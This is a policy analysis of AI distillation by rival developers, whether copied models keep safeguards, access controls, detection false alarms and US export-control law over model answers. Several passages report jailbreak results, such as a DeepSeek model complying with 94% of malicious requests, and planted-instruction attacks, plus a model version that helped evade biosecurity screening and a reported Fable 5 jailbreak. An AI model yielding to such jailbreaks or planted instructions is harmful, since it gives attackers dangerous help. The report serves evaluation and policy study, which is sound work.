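"Negligible" may also slightly understate what DeepSeek gained. The s1 student improved greatly after training on only a thousand well-chosen answers, so 150,000 could be enough to matter. But s1 started from a model that had not learned to reason at length, whereas DeepSeek had been building its own reasoning models for over a year by the time of Anthropic's disclosure.

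Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power, or compute, in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. It then looks at how much compute a company that far behind in spending might save through distillation.

After DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, they reached scores on a set of graduate-level science questions that would have taken several times as much compute to reach through original training. On a mathematics test, it would have taken at least a hundred times as much. Epoch distrusts such large gains on single tests, so it also looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch treats this as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because Olmo 3 also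 used other improvements. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, perform almost as well as the originals. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

Epoch tentatively concludes from this evidence that copying can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the saving were threefold, a developer with 10% of a rival's compute would compete as if it had 30%. That would be a large benefit, but the developer would still be well behind. Epoch calls its evidence patchy, and the figures measure different things (tokens in one case, model size in another), so "several-fold" is better read as an informed guess than as a measurement.

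### Has reinforcement learning made copying less useful?

Much of the disagreement is about reinforcement learning. Klein argues that distillation lets a rival extract the abilities that an American company spent heavily to develop through reinforcement learning. Lambert replies that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts, and generating the attempts takes most of the compute.

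Each argument seems to fit a different kind of student model. Training on R1's answers improved DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student more than reinforcement learning alone improved a similar model, which supports Klein. But that student was a small model learning from a much stronger one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and performs nearly as well as the models it allegedly copied, so it presumably had less to gain from their answers and more to gain from its own reinforcement learning.

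Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers mainly use copied answers to start a model off, especially in a field that is new to the model. For example, on a physics benchmark where American models are far ahead, a developer could collect problems, get a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune on them, but would still have a great deal of filtering, testing and reinforcement learning to do. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind leading open training sets have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

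Beren, a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, takes much the same view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Beren calls text from frontier models a fantastic and fairly efficient way to get reasoning started, but thinks Chinese developers would not suffer much if they lost access to it. Both writers work on models outside the largest American companies, and Lambert's team used text from other models, so they have some interest in playing down the harm. But they have also trained models like these, unlike most of the officials making the accusations.

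The strongest argument against them is that copying can help with reinforcement learning too. According to Anthropic, developers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks for their own models, and DeepSeek had it grade answers. The student model would then learn from its own attempts, but with tasks and grades supplied by Claude. Lambert doubts that this mattered much, because the scale was small and a model's grades are unreliable. His doubts about scale carry less weight for MiniMax or Alibaba, whose campaigns were far larger, although Anthropic reported the grading only for DeepSeek.

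The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* takes the opposite view to Lambert's. It draws on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, which it says document a deliberate effort to copy step-by-step reasoning from leading models. Some of the papers deal with avoiding detection, and many of their authors have ties to the military or the defence industry. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers consider copying worthwhile, but a survey of papers cannot establish how much it improved Kimi or Qwen.

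The two sides disagree sharply about Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because Anthropic released Fable in June 2026 and K3 came out on 16 July. Five weeks was enough time to collect answers, as MiniMax's switch within a day shows, but probably too little for those answers to shape more than the last stages of training. Epoch treats three months as a plausible length for a single training run. Earlier Claude models may have contributed more, but Kratsios's accusation was about Fable.

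### Chips, talent and text from the web

Even a precise count of copied answers would not show how much they helped, because Chinese progress has several other possible explanations. Compute is the most awkward of these for the accusers, because American officials have themselves alleged that Chinese developers obtained restricted chips. Quartz (2026) reported that Kratsios, in the same statement about Kimi K3, alleged that Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Just Security cites a senior American official who believed that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips. If these allegations are true, some of the improvement that officials attribute to copying came from the hardware. A company might also need the chips to use the answers, in which case the gains could not be neatly divided between the two.

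Talent and borrowed ideas also matter. DeepSeek's researchers have introduced efficient methods of their own that other developers noticed. Developers can also rebuild a rival's invention without copying any answers, because they know where to look once they know that something works. As examples, Epoch cites the several companies that produced reasoning models within months of o1 and the small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Such borrowing also helps the leading companies, so it does less to narrow their lead.

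Rivals get some text from American models without any secret campaign. People post their conversations with chatbots online, and anyone who trains on much of the web will pick some up. Developers can also buy conversation logs from services whose customers used an American model legitimately, according to Tom's Hardware. In evidence to the House Select Committee in April 2026, Mahmood said that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve R1. "External data" could cover any of these sources, as well as answers that DeepSeek requested itself.

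Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models do not separate these causes either. SCSP measures the gap with Epoch's capability index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before or around the time the agencies say the campaigns began, "at least late 2024". The gap grew during some of the months when copying was supposedly most intense. But Chinese developers might have fallen even further behind without copying, and SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

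Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind when CAISI tested it, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Companies that copy each new model after its release would show a steady lag, but so would capable companies with less compute.

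A good test would be to train the same large model twice, once with copied answers and once without. Outsiders cannot afford this, and a company that had done it would be unlikely to publish the results. The next best test would be to observe what happened if American providers managed to cut off the supply of copied answers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for companies that rely on copying, with independent developers suffering more than large technology groups, which have plenty of their own data. If Chinese progress slowed sharply after the cut-off while the supply of chips stayed the same, the agencies' "critical core" claim would look much more plausible.

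The evidence so far suggests that rival developers have made real but limited gains from copied answers. Copying probably saved some companies time and compute, especially in fields that were new to them, and it probably mattered more to MiniMax than to DeepSeek.

### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic's warning about proliferation also depends on the claim that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because a student model runs without the provider's filters, although it may copy some of the teacher's refusals, as early models trained on ChatGPT's answers did.

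CAISI's tests of DeepSeek seem to support Anthropic's claim. The testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past refusals. With it, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material it was working on.

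The results for Z.AI, which the agencies also accuse of distillation, are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about cyber attacks, even with a jailbreak. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. However, it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software flaws but were not overtly malicious.

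Moonshot's record is less complete. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking's abilities and political censorship but not its safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attack development or offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

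These evaluations show that several Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones. They don't establish whether copying is the reason, because none of them compares a distilled model with an otherwise similar one trained without another model's answers. A developer that spent little on safety would probably release a permissive model whether or not it had copied. The difference between GLM-5.2 and R1-0528 suggests that the developer's own choices matter a good deal.

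CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to write safe replies to politically sensitive questions. Both companies can evidently train a model to avoid a subject when they want to, or when their government expects it.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to Z.AI. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, without any filters that Z.AI's service might have. This is probably the right comparison for proliferation, because anyone can download the model. Being downloadable also makes it less important whether the model lost safeguards through copying, since, as CAISI notes, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

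Copying may also fail to pass on some dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2% with their filters switched off. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyber attacks, so a rival that trained on Claude's answers would get plenty of general knowledge and programming but very little about advanced cyber attacks.

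If this plausible idea is right, a provider's filters limit what copiers can take as well as what customers can ask. But GLM-5.2 does not fit it. CAISI found that the model's cyber abilities matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, while its overall abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was released in June, so it lagged by about four months in cyber abilities and about six overall. If Z.AI copied as much as the agencies allege, the filters did not leave its model especially weak in the field they were meant to protect.

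## Can a provider know whom it serves?

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the way most frontier companies now offer their models. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets outsiders send questions and receive answers. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

The case for structured access starts from Shevlane's argument that releasing how-to information has "no sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good uses of a technology but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers looked for one with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate replies until they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of the model. People who release information also can't take it back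 or stop others from passing it on. Under structured access, the provider keeps the model and can make users log in, limit their questions, monitor what they do, cut off anyone who breaks the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

This argument works better for model weights than for answers. Once a provider has explained how to do something, closing the user's account doesn't take that knowledge back. The provider therefore has to work out whom it is dealing with before it has answered many questions.

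### Location and ownership

The simplest control is to refuse connections from certain countries. OpenAI blocks mainland China and Hong Kong, while Google serves Hong Kong, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. But a location check shows only where a connection seems to start, and the user may be elsewhere. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* notes that such limits don't stop skilled actors. Location is also a crude guide to danger, since country blocks can exclude a student in Shanghai while still admitting a criminal in Britain.

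In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations controlled by companies from places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary could distil Claude for its parent. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the ban the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company, and reported that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

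A customer's ownership is more informative than its location, but harder to discover. An investor with 40% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors would fall below the threshold. Anthropic's broader wording about control would still cover that investor, but Anthropic could enforce it only if it found out. By July 2026, companies including Ant Financial and ByteDance had allegedly gained access to Claude despite the ban, and Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

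In the same month, a dispute arose over customers who weren't hiding their identity. OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies that the American government accuses of ties to China's military, though Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. The list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, so the sales were legal.

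OpenAI replied that it lets some Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It added that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". Google said its usage policies forbid distillation.

One practical argument for OpenAI's position is that a company that signs up under its own name is easier to watch than one that uses a stranger's account. In June, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, but by then it had already answered their queries. Anthropic's ban may not have worked any better, since it was already in force during Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude. A ban does make enforcement simpler, because Anthropic can close any account it traces to Alibaba without proving that anyone copied anything.

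The Atlantic Council compares this problem to the trade in spyware. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, added spyware to their control list. Some states never joined, others enforced the rules loosely, and vendors moved to wherever the controls were weakest. After export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, it used a foreign subsidiary to reach the European market. The think tank concludes that a fixed list of companies and countries goes out of date as company structures change. It wants sellers to disclose and check ownership throughout the chain of resellers and customers, and governments to track the people who run restricted companies as well as the companies' names.

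The comparison with spyware is good on the difficulty of tracing owners but weaker elsewhere. Spyware sellers moved in order to sell, whereas AI customers buy through subsidiaries. An AI provider also has its own reasons to turn away a customer who might copy its model, and it can monitor how customers use the product after the sale.

### The person behind the account

A subsidiary at least opens an account in the name of a company that the provider can look up. A reseller sells other people access to its accounts, so the provider knows who holds an account but not who uses it.

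Nobody seems to know how large this trade is. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* says that six of the thirty companies in one Beijing office building resell AI access, and that China has tens of thousands of such businesses. The story repeats a South Korean newspaper's report, which relies partly on an American one, and the national figure sounds like a guess. According to the story, many of the customers are scholars and engineers who prefer Claude for writing code. Anthropic would cut off these people along with any dangerous users by closing a reseller's account.

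The reseller can also change or sell what passes through it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports a test by the German research centre CISPA of a service that claimed to offer Gemini 2.5. The service scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 83.82% for Gemini 2.5 through Google's own API, which suggests that customers were getting a weaker model. Resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations, so a programmer who only wanted help with some code may unknowingly supply data to a distillation campaign. In that case, neither the account holder nor the user is training the student model.

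Identity checks tie an account to a real person or a registered company. This makes it harder to open thousands of fraudulent accounts, as the alleged copying campaigns did. After its February disclosure, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational, research and startup accounts, which it considers high-risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. But a genuine passport doesn't show what its owner intends, and someone planning a first crime has no criminal record. The check also takes place when the account is opened, before any questions are asked, and someone else may use the account later.

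### What the traffic can show

A provider that can't be sure who its users are can still watch how they behave. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the signs of a copying campaign that the NSA, CISA and the FBI listed in their September advisory. They include use that continues day and night without human pauses, individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Each sign has innocent explanations. For example, a business whose software agents work overnight also shows continuous use.

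Shevlane suggested quotas on questions as a defence against copying, but a quota on each account does little if a campaign has enough accounts. The accounts in the Alibaba case averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which a busy programmer might easily exceed. Some accounts were presumably much busier than others, but the average shows why Anthropic looks for coordination between accounts and doesn't rely on counting each one's questions.

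Usage patterns are much less useful for detecting small-scale copying or a single novice. A thousand questions, enough for a training set like the one used for s1, would hardly stand out. Someone who asks a model for help with a dangerous project over several months may send fewer messages than a student revising for exams, so the provider could detect that person only from the content of the questions.

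### Refusals, filters and hidden reasoning

Providers train models to refuse certain requests and use separate classifiers to filter questions and answers. Both safeguards depend on the content rather than on who is asking, so they work the same way when a user gives a false name or goes through a reseller.

Defenders and attackers can send a filter the same words. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may both ask whether a piece of software has a flaw. Unless the filter has other information about them, it has to give both the same reply, so it cannot refuse the gang without also refusing the hospital. Filters also do not stop copiers from training on harmless-looking answers, the problem Kaunismaa and colleagues identified.

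A model's refusals and the filters around it can fail separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of an OpenAI model before its release in November. With the biological classifiers switched off, one early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused. Versions with all safeguards on refused these requests throughout, so an ordinary customer would not have noticed that one layer was missing. SecureBio found the gap because OpenAI let it test the layers one at a time. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the updated version refused every such request.

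Some providers also hide a model's reasoning, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the final answer. Anthropic has tools to detect attempts to extract it. But customers often want an explanation, and a model that can explain an answer can write new reasoning for it, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to find mistakes, such as the invented figures that Mythos 5's testers complained about.

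### Secretly altered answers

The agencies also recommend making answers less useful to copiers. A provider can vary its replies to customers it suspects, reach correct answers by different lines of reasoning, limit how deeply the model reasons, or send the questions to a weaker model without telling the customer. Once it has confirmed malicious copying, it can alter the answers themselves without notice. It can also use differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's output, but stronger protection makes the model less accurate and less useful.

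It is unclear how much this would damage a student model. The s1 student improved despite the many wrong answers in its training set, so occasional wrong results may matter little if the reasoning is still worth learning from. Spoiling the reasoning would probably hurt the copier more, but it would also hurt anyone else who received the spoiled version.

A provider might wrongly suspect a small engineering company that leaves software agents running overnight. If the provider secretly switches the company to a weaker model, the company still pays for the best one, and when its code fails, its engineers look for the fault in their own work. If the provider refused service instead, the company could complain or go to a competitor, but it has no reason to do either when it doesn't know about the downgrade. If the work involves a medical device or a bridge, the harm could reach people who never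 used the model.

The agencies limit this danger by reserving altered answers for confirmed cases, and they say that safety researchers and outside evaluators should know when a provider changes a model. But the provider decides what counts as confirmed. An evaluator the provider doesn't know about could publish test results for a model that other customers never get. Even a correct decision can harm ordinary engineers, because a reseller's account may carry their questions along with those of copiers, and all of them would get the altered answers.

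### Ten thousand false alarms

False alarms are likely to be common because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million users, of whom 100 are dangerous, and a detector that catches 95% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. The detector would catch 95 dangerous users but also flag about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags would be dangerous.

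Catching every dangerous user would hardly change this, since it would add only five people to those flagged. For half the flagged users to be dangerous, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000 innocent users.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 90 dangerous users and 10 innocent ones flagged. But checks often make mistakes for the same reason. A virologist who asks about dangerous viruses for work would probably set off both, so far more than ten innocent people would remain flagged.

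The same detector would do much better against mass copying, because there are many more accounts to find. If 25,000 of the 10 million accounts belonged to a copying campaign, it would catch 23,750 of them and wrongly flag about 9,975 others. Around 70% of the flagged accounts would then belong to the campaign. This may be one reason providers have published much more about catching copiers than about catching dangerous individuals. Coordinated accounts are also easier to detect than a lone user because finding one can lead to the others.

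The provider's response to a flag matters as much as the error rate. At 20 minutes per case, reviewing the roughly 10,100 flags in the first example would take about 3,400 hours. That is two people's work for a year, which a large company can afford. Closing the accounts automatically would punish about 10,000 innocent people to stop 95. Secretly altering their answers would punish the same people, and they wouldn't know to object.

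### Who gets trusted access

A provider can avoid some of these false alarms through trusted access, which restricts sensitive capabilities to users who apply and pass a check of their identity and purpose. The provider then has to judge thousands of applicants instead of millions of users, and the applicants have a reason to supply evidence about themselves.

Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing. It has announced an extension to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, and Fortune (2026) mentions institutions in Japan and South Korea. Anthropic chooses organisations rather than members of the public, and its selection process is much harder for outsiders to discern than OpenAI's. Foreign users' access also depends on the American government. CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign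 access* (2026) reported that the government briefly barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

OpenAI publishes more of its rules. It launched its cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. In the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, several general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models and covers authorised attacks, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The Stack wrote that a new security model would go only to those "in the inner circle".

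An individual applying for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves a sign-in is genuine. OpenAI also weighs the risks, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Only approved businesses can normally join Daybreak Red. Individuals, including independent security researchers, can't apply, so they don't get the reduced refusals that Red members get on OpenAI's newest models.

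Members may not resell their access or build it into products for their customers. This rule is meant to ensure that the organisation that holds the account is also the one using it. Within an approved company, administrators choose which employees or projects get access, so OpenAI partly relies on the employer to know its staff. Members must also test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI can ask about this, but a conversation alone would seldom prove who owns the system.

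These checks also exclude people by accident. Daybreak isn't available in every region. If an applicant remains ineligible after failing verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has apologised for a technical fault in its verification process. When it fixed the fault, it removed the affected Blue users' access and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

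In biology, OpenAI mostly vets institutions. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations that want to use its general models for legitimate research to describe themselves and their planned work. Its specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, has a separate process. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, applications are open to organisations with business agreements and to academic laboratories at American universities, but buying a subscription doesn't guarantee access. Applicants must be doing legitimate scientific research, according to OpenAI's *Request access* page. A university laboratory outside the United States can't use the academic route, and an amateur or a scientist between jobs has no obvious way to get access.

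Since May 2026 a related programme, Rosalind Biodefense, has offered the model to selected developers and government partners. OpenAI covers the access costs of developers who build tools such as early-warning systems and diagnostics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes a separate scheme, lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers, and says that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

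An institution's good name is useful evidence because the institution has premises, a reputation to lose and usually its own safety rules, but it is weaker evidence about the people who work there. A check on Urenco, for example, would have given no reason to suspect Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked there. Unlike such an employer, a provider can keep a record of each account's queries and review it if something goes wrong.

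Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access gives developers too much power over who may do what, especially when they profit from selling access. One reply is that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane also points out that letting everyone use a technology freely doesn't give them a say in the rules for its use. Daybreak falls well short of outside oversight, since OpenAI sets the test, applies it and handles the complaints.

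## Does export-control law cover a model's answer?

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own rules about whom to serve, but American law also lets the government decide who may receive certain technical information. That law probably covers some of the answers AI models give. But its drafters had blueprints, letters and visiting engineers in mind, and it is hard to apply to a product that generates new text for millions of strangers every day.

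### Two sets of rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) apply to weapons and other military equipment on the US Munitions List, which the State Department keeps. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to dual-use items and most other commercial goods.

The two main sets of US export-control rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations, cover information as well as equipment. Sending controlled information out of the United States by any means, including a telephone call, is an export. So is releasing it to a foreign national inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an engineer in Ohio explains how to make a controlled radar part to a visiting colleague from Brazil, the engineer has exported that information to Brazil,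 even though it never left the country. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose.

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | "Technical data" needed to design, make, operate or repair military equipment on the list | "Technology" needed to develop, produce or use an item |
| Country that a deemed export goes to | Every country where the recipient holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency | The recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency |
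| Public information left out | Information in the "public domain" through listed routes, such as bookshops and libraries | Information "published" without limits on passing it on, including on open websites |

Many exports need no licence, particularly under the EAR, where the requirement depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. ITAR is stricter and requires State Department approval for most exports of technical data.

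The rules also restrict some kinds of help. ITAR separately controls "defense services", which include assisting or training foreigners to design or make military equipment. The EAR forbid Americans to support certain foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes when they know that their work may help, even if they transfer no controlled item. These provisions come closer to covering know-how than the definitions of information do, because advice on why a test failed might count as assistance even if each fact in it came from a textbook. But they assume that a person gives the help, and the EAR provision also requires that person to know what the help is for. A provider may not know who is asking its model for help or why.

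### Who exports an answer?

The Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, argues in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, that export-control law already covers some model answers. The legal definitions of controlled information depend on what the information is for, not on where it came from. A detailed schematic of a missile's guidance system is therefore technical data whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it.

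It is harder to identify the exporter, who has to get the licence and pay the penalty for not having one. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The institute reasons that the user cannot be the exporter, because the user is the recipient. That leaves the company that built the model and gave the user access. It has some control over what leaves the country, because it chooses the safeguards and decides which users to screen. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so a company could be liable even if a user jailbroke its model.

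The weak point in this argument is the word "determine", because a provider neither picks nor reads an answer before sending it, unlike an engineer who knows which drawing they are emailing. The institute could reply that a company is still the sender if it sets up a machine to post documents unread. It calls its conclusion only "the most defensible analysis", which seems about right.

The argument is also clearest when one company builds the model, runs it and deals directly with the user. It is less clear when a reseller is involved. Suppose a reseller in Singapore passes an answer to a customer in Shanghai. The provider has sent the answer to Singapore, which might be legal without a licence, and the reseller has arguably re-exported it to China. The provider's legal position would then depend partly on whether it had reason to know where the answer was going.

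If the institute is right, providers have a duty they can hardly carry out. To check one answer, a provider would need to know how the regulations classify the information, whether it is already public, and the user's nationality and location. Classification usually takes an expert hours. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location, as providers' experience with identity checks shows.

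If a provider instead blocked every subject the regulations cover, the model would become useless to many students and engineers, because those subjects include aerospace, advanced manufacturing and much else. The institute therefore wants the government to focus on the most sensitive technologies and set less demanding standards for the rest.

Deemed exports also create a risk inside AI companies. Many of their researchers are foreign nationals, and some work with unreleased models that have fewer safeguards than the public versions. This risk is easier to manage because the company knows who its staff are. Universities and defence contractors already use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, training and records of who had access to what. An AI company could do the same and also log its employees' conversations with its models.

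### Tests on four companies' models

The institute also tested whether models can produce controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who used to help the State Department decide whether items belonged on the Munitions List. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category. The testers did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

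This is good evidence that the legal problem is real, but weak evidence of how dangerous the answers were. Nobody built anything from them, so they may have contained errors that would have ruined the device. The institute has not named the categories, to avoid giving others a guide, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. "At least one category" could mean one success among many failures. The expert's opinion, however well informed, is not an official ruling, which only the State Department can give.

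The article also leaves out how the expert established that the information was not already public. This matters because information in the public domain is not technical data.

### When is an answer already public?

Models learn largely from public text, so much of what they write may already be published. If a model repeats a paragraph from a published textbook, neither set of rules applies to the information. The institute gives three reasons why this exclusion will not cover every answer.

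A model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. Suppose one article gives the alloy for a part, another the temperature for treating it, and a third the order of the steps. A model that puts them together has produced a method that appears in none of the three. The institute thinks export controls can cover such a method. A provider would probably reply that public information stays public even when someone arranges it usefully. The regulations do not settle this clearly, and the answer may depend on how much the model had to derive, since the case for control is stronger for a correct figure that appears in no source than for a summary of published facts.

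A second reason is that the EAR and ITAR define public information differently. Anything on an open website counts as published under the EAR. ITAR lists particular routes into the public domain, so a document posted online may be published under the EAR but not be in the public domain under ITAR.

The institute also argues that a provider does not publish an answer by sending it to one user, even if anyone can open an account. This is probably correct, although the EAR treat information as published if anyone who wants it can buy a subscription to it, and a chat product sells subscriptions. A chat product may give two users different answers to the same question, whereas a journal sends all its subscribers the same article. Most providers also refuse customers in some countries, so not everyone who wants a subscription can buy one.

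Trusted access weakens the exclusion further, because a provider can hardly claim that answers it gives only to vetted users are available to the public. Vetting therefore makes it easier for the government to argue that an answer needs a licence, even though it also makes the answer less likely to reach a dangerous person.

### Renting a computer or asking a question

The best precedent for providers may be BIS's older advice on cloud computing, in which a company rents out time on its machines. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised that the EAR did not apply to the service of providing computing capacity, because the company was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also treated the customer, not the cloud company, as the exporter of data the customer stored on the rented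 machines.

A chat product resembles this in one respect, since the provider keeps the weights and the user only uses the model. If the advice applied, giving someone access to a model would not by itself be an export, however capable the model was.

But the advice assumes that the cloud company sends the customer none of its own technology. A customer who rents a machine to run an aircraft simulation supplies both the program and the aircraft's design, so the results are the customer's own work. When a user asks a model to design a part, the design comes from the provider's machine. The old advice is therefore a fairly good defence for providing access in general, but a poor one when the answer itself contains controlled technology.

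Some uses fall between storing a user's information and supplying new information. For example, an engineer might paste in a company's controlled drawings and ask the model to find a mistake. Most of the sensitive information comes from the user, which looks more like cloud storage, but the correction comes from the model and might be the most valuable part.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the government used export controls against a public model for the first time, and it targeted access to the whole model rather than particular answers.

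On 2 June an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days to review advanced models before release. The order expressly did not require anyone to get a licence. According to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, Anthropic gave the government an early look at its new model and worked with it to reduce the risks. Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

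The order against both models came within days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter told the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

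On 26 June the government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide. In the meantime the company had changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, which would help it obey a narrower future order without cutting off Americans.

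The government has not published the letter. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Most of what outsiders know about the letter's contents, however, comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the order look unreasonable.

Anthropic says the letter gave no specific reason, and that the company understood the cause to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It says the technique amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The technique turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same.

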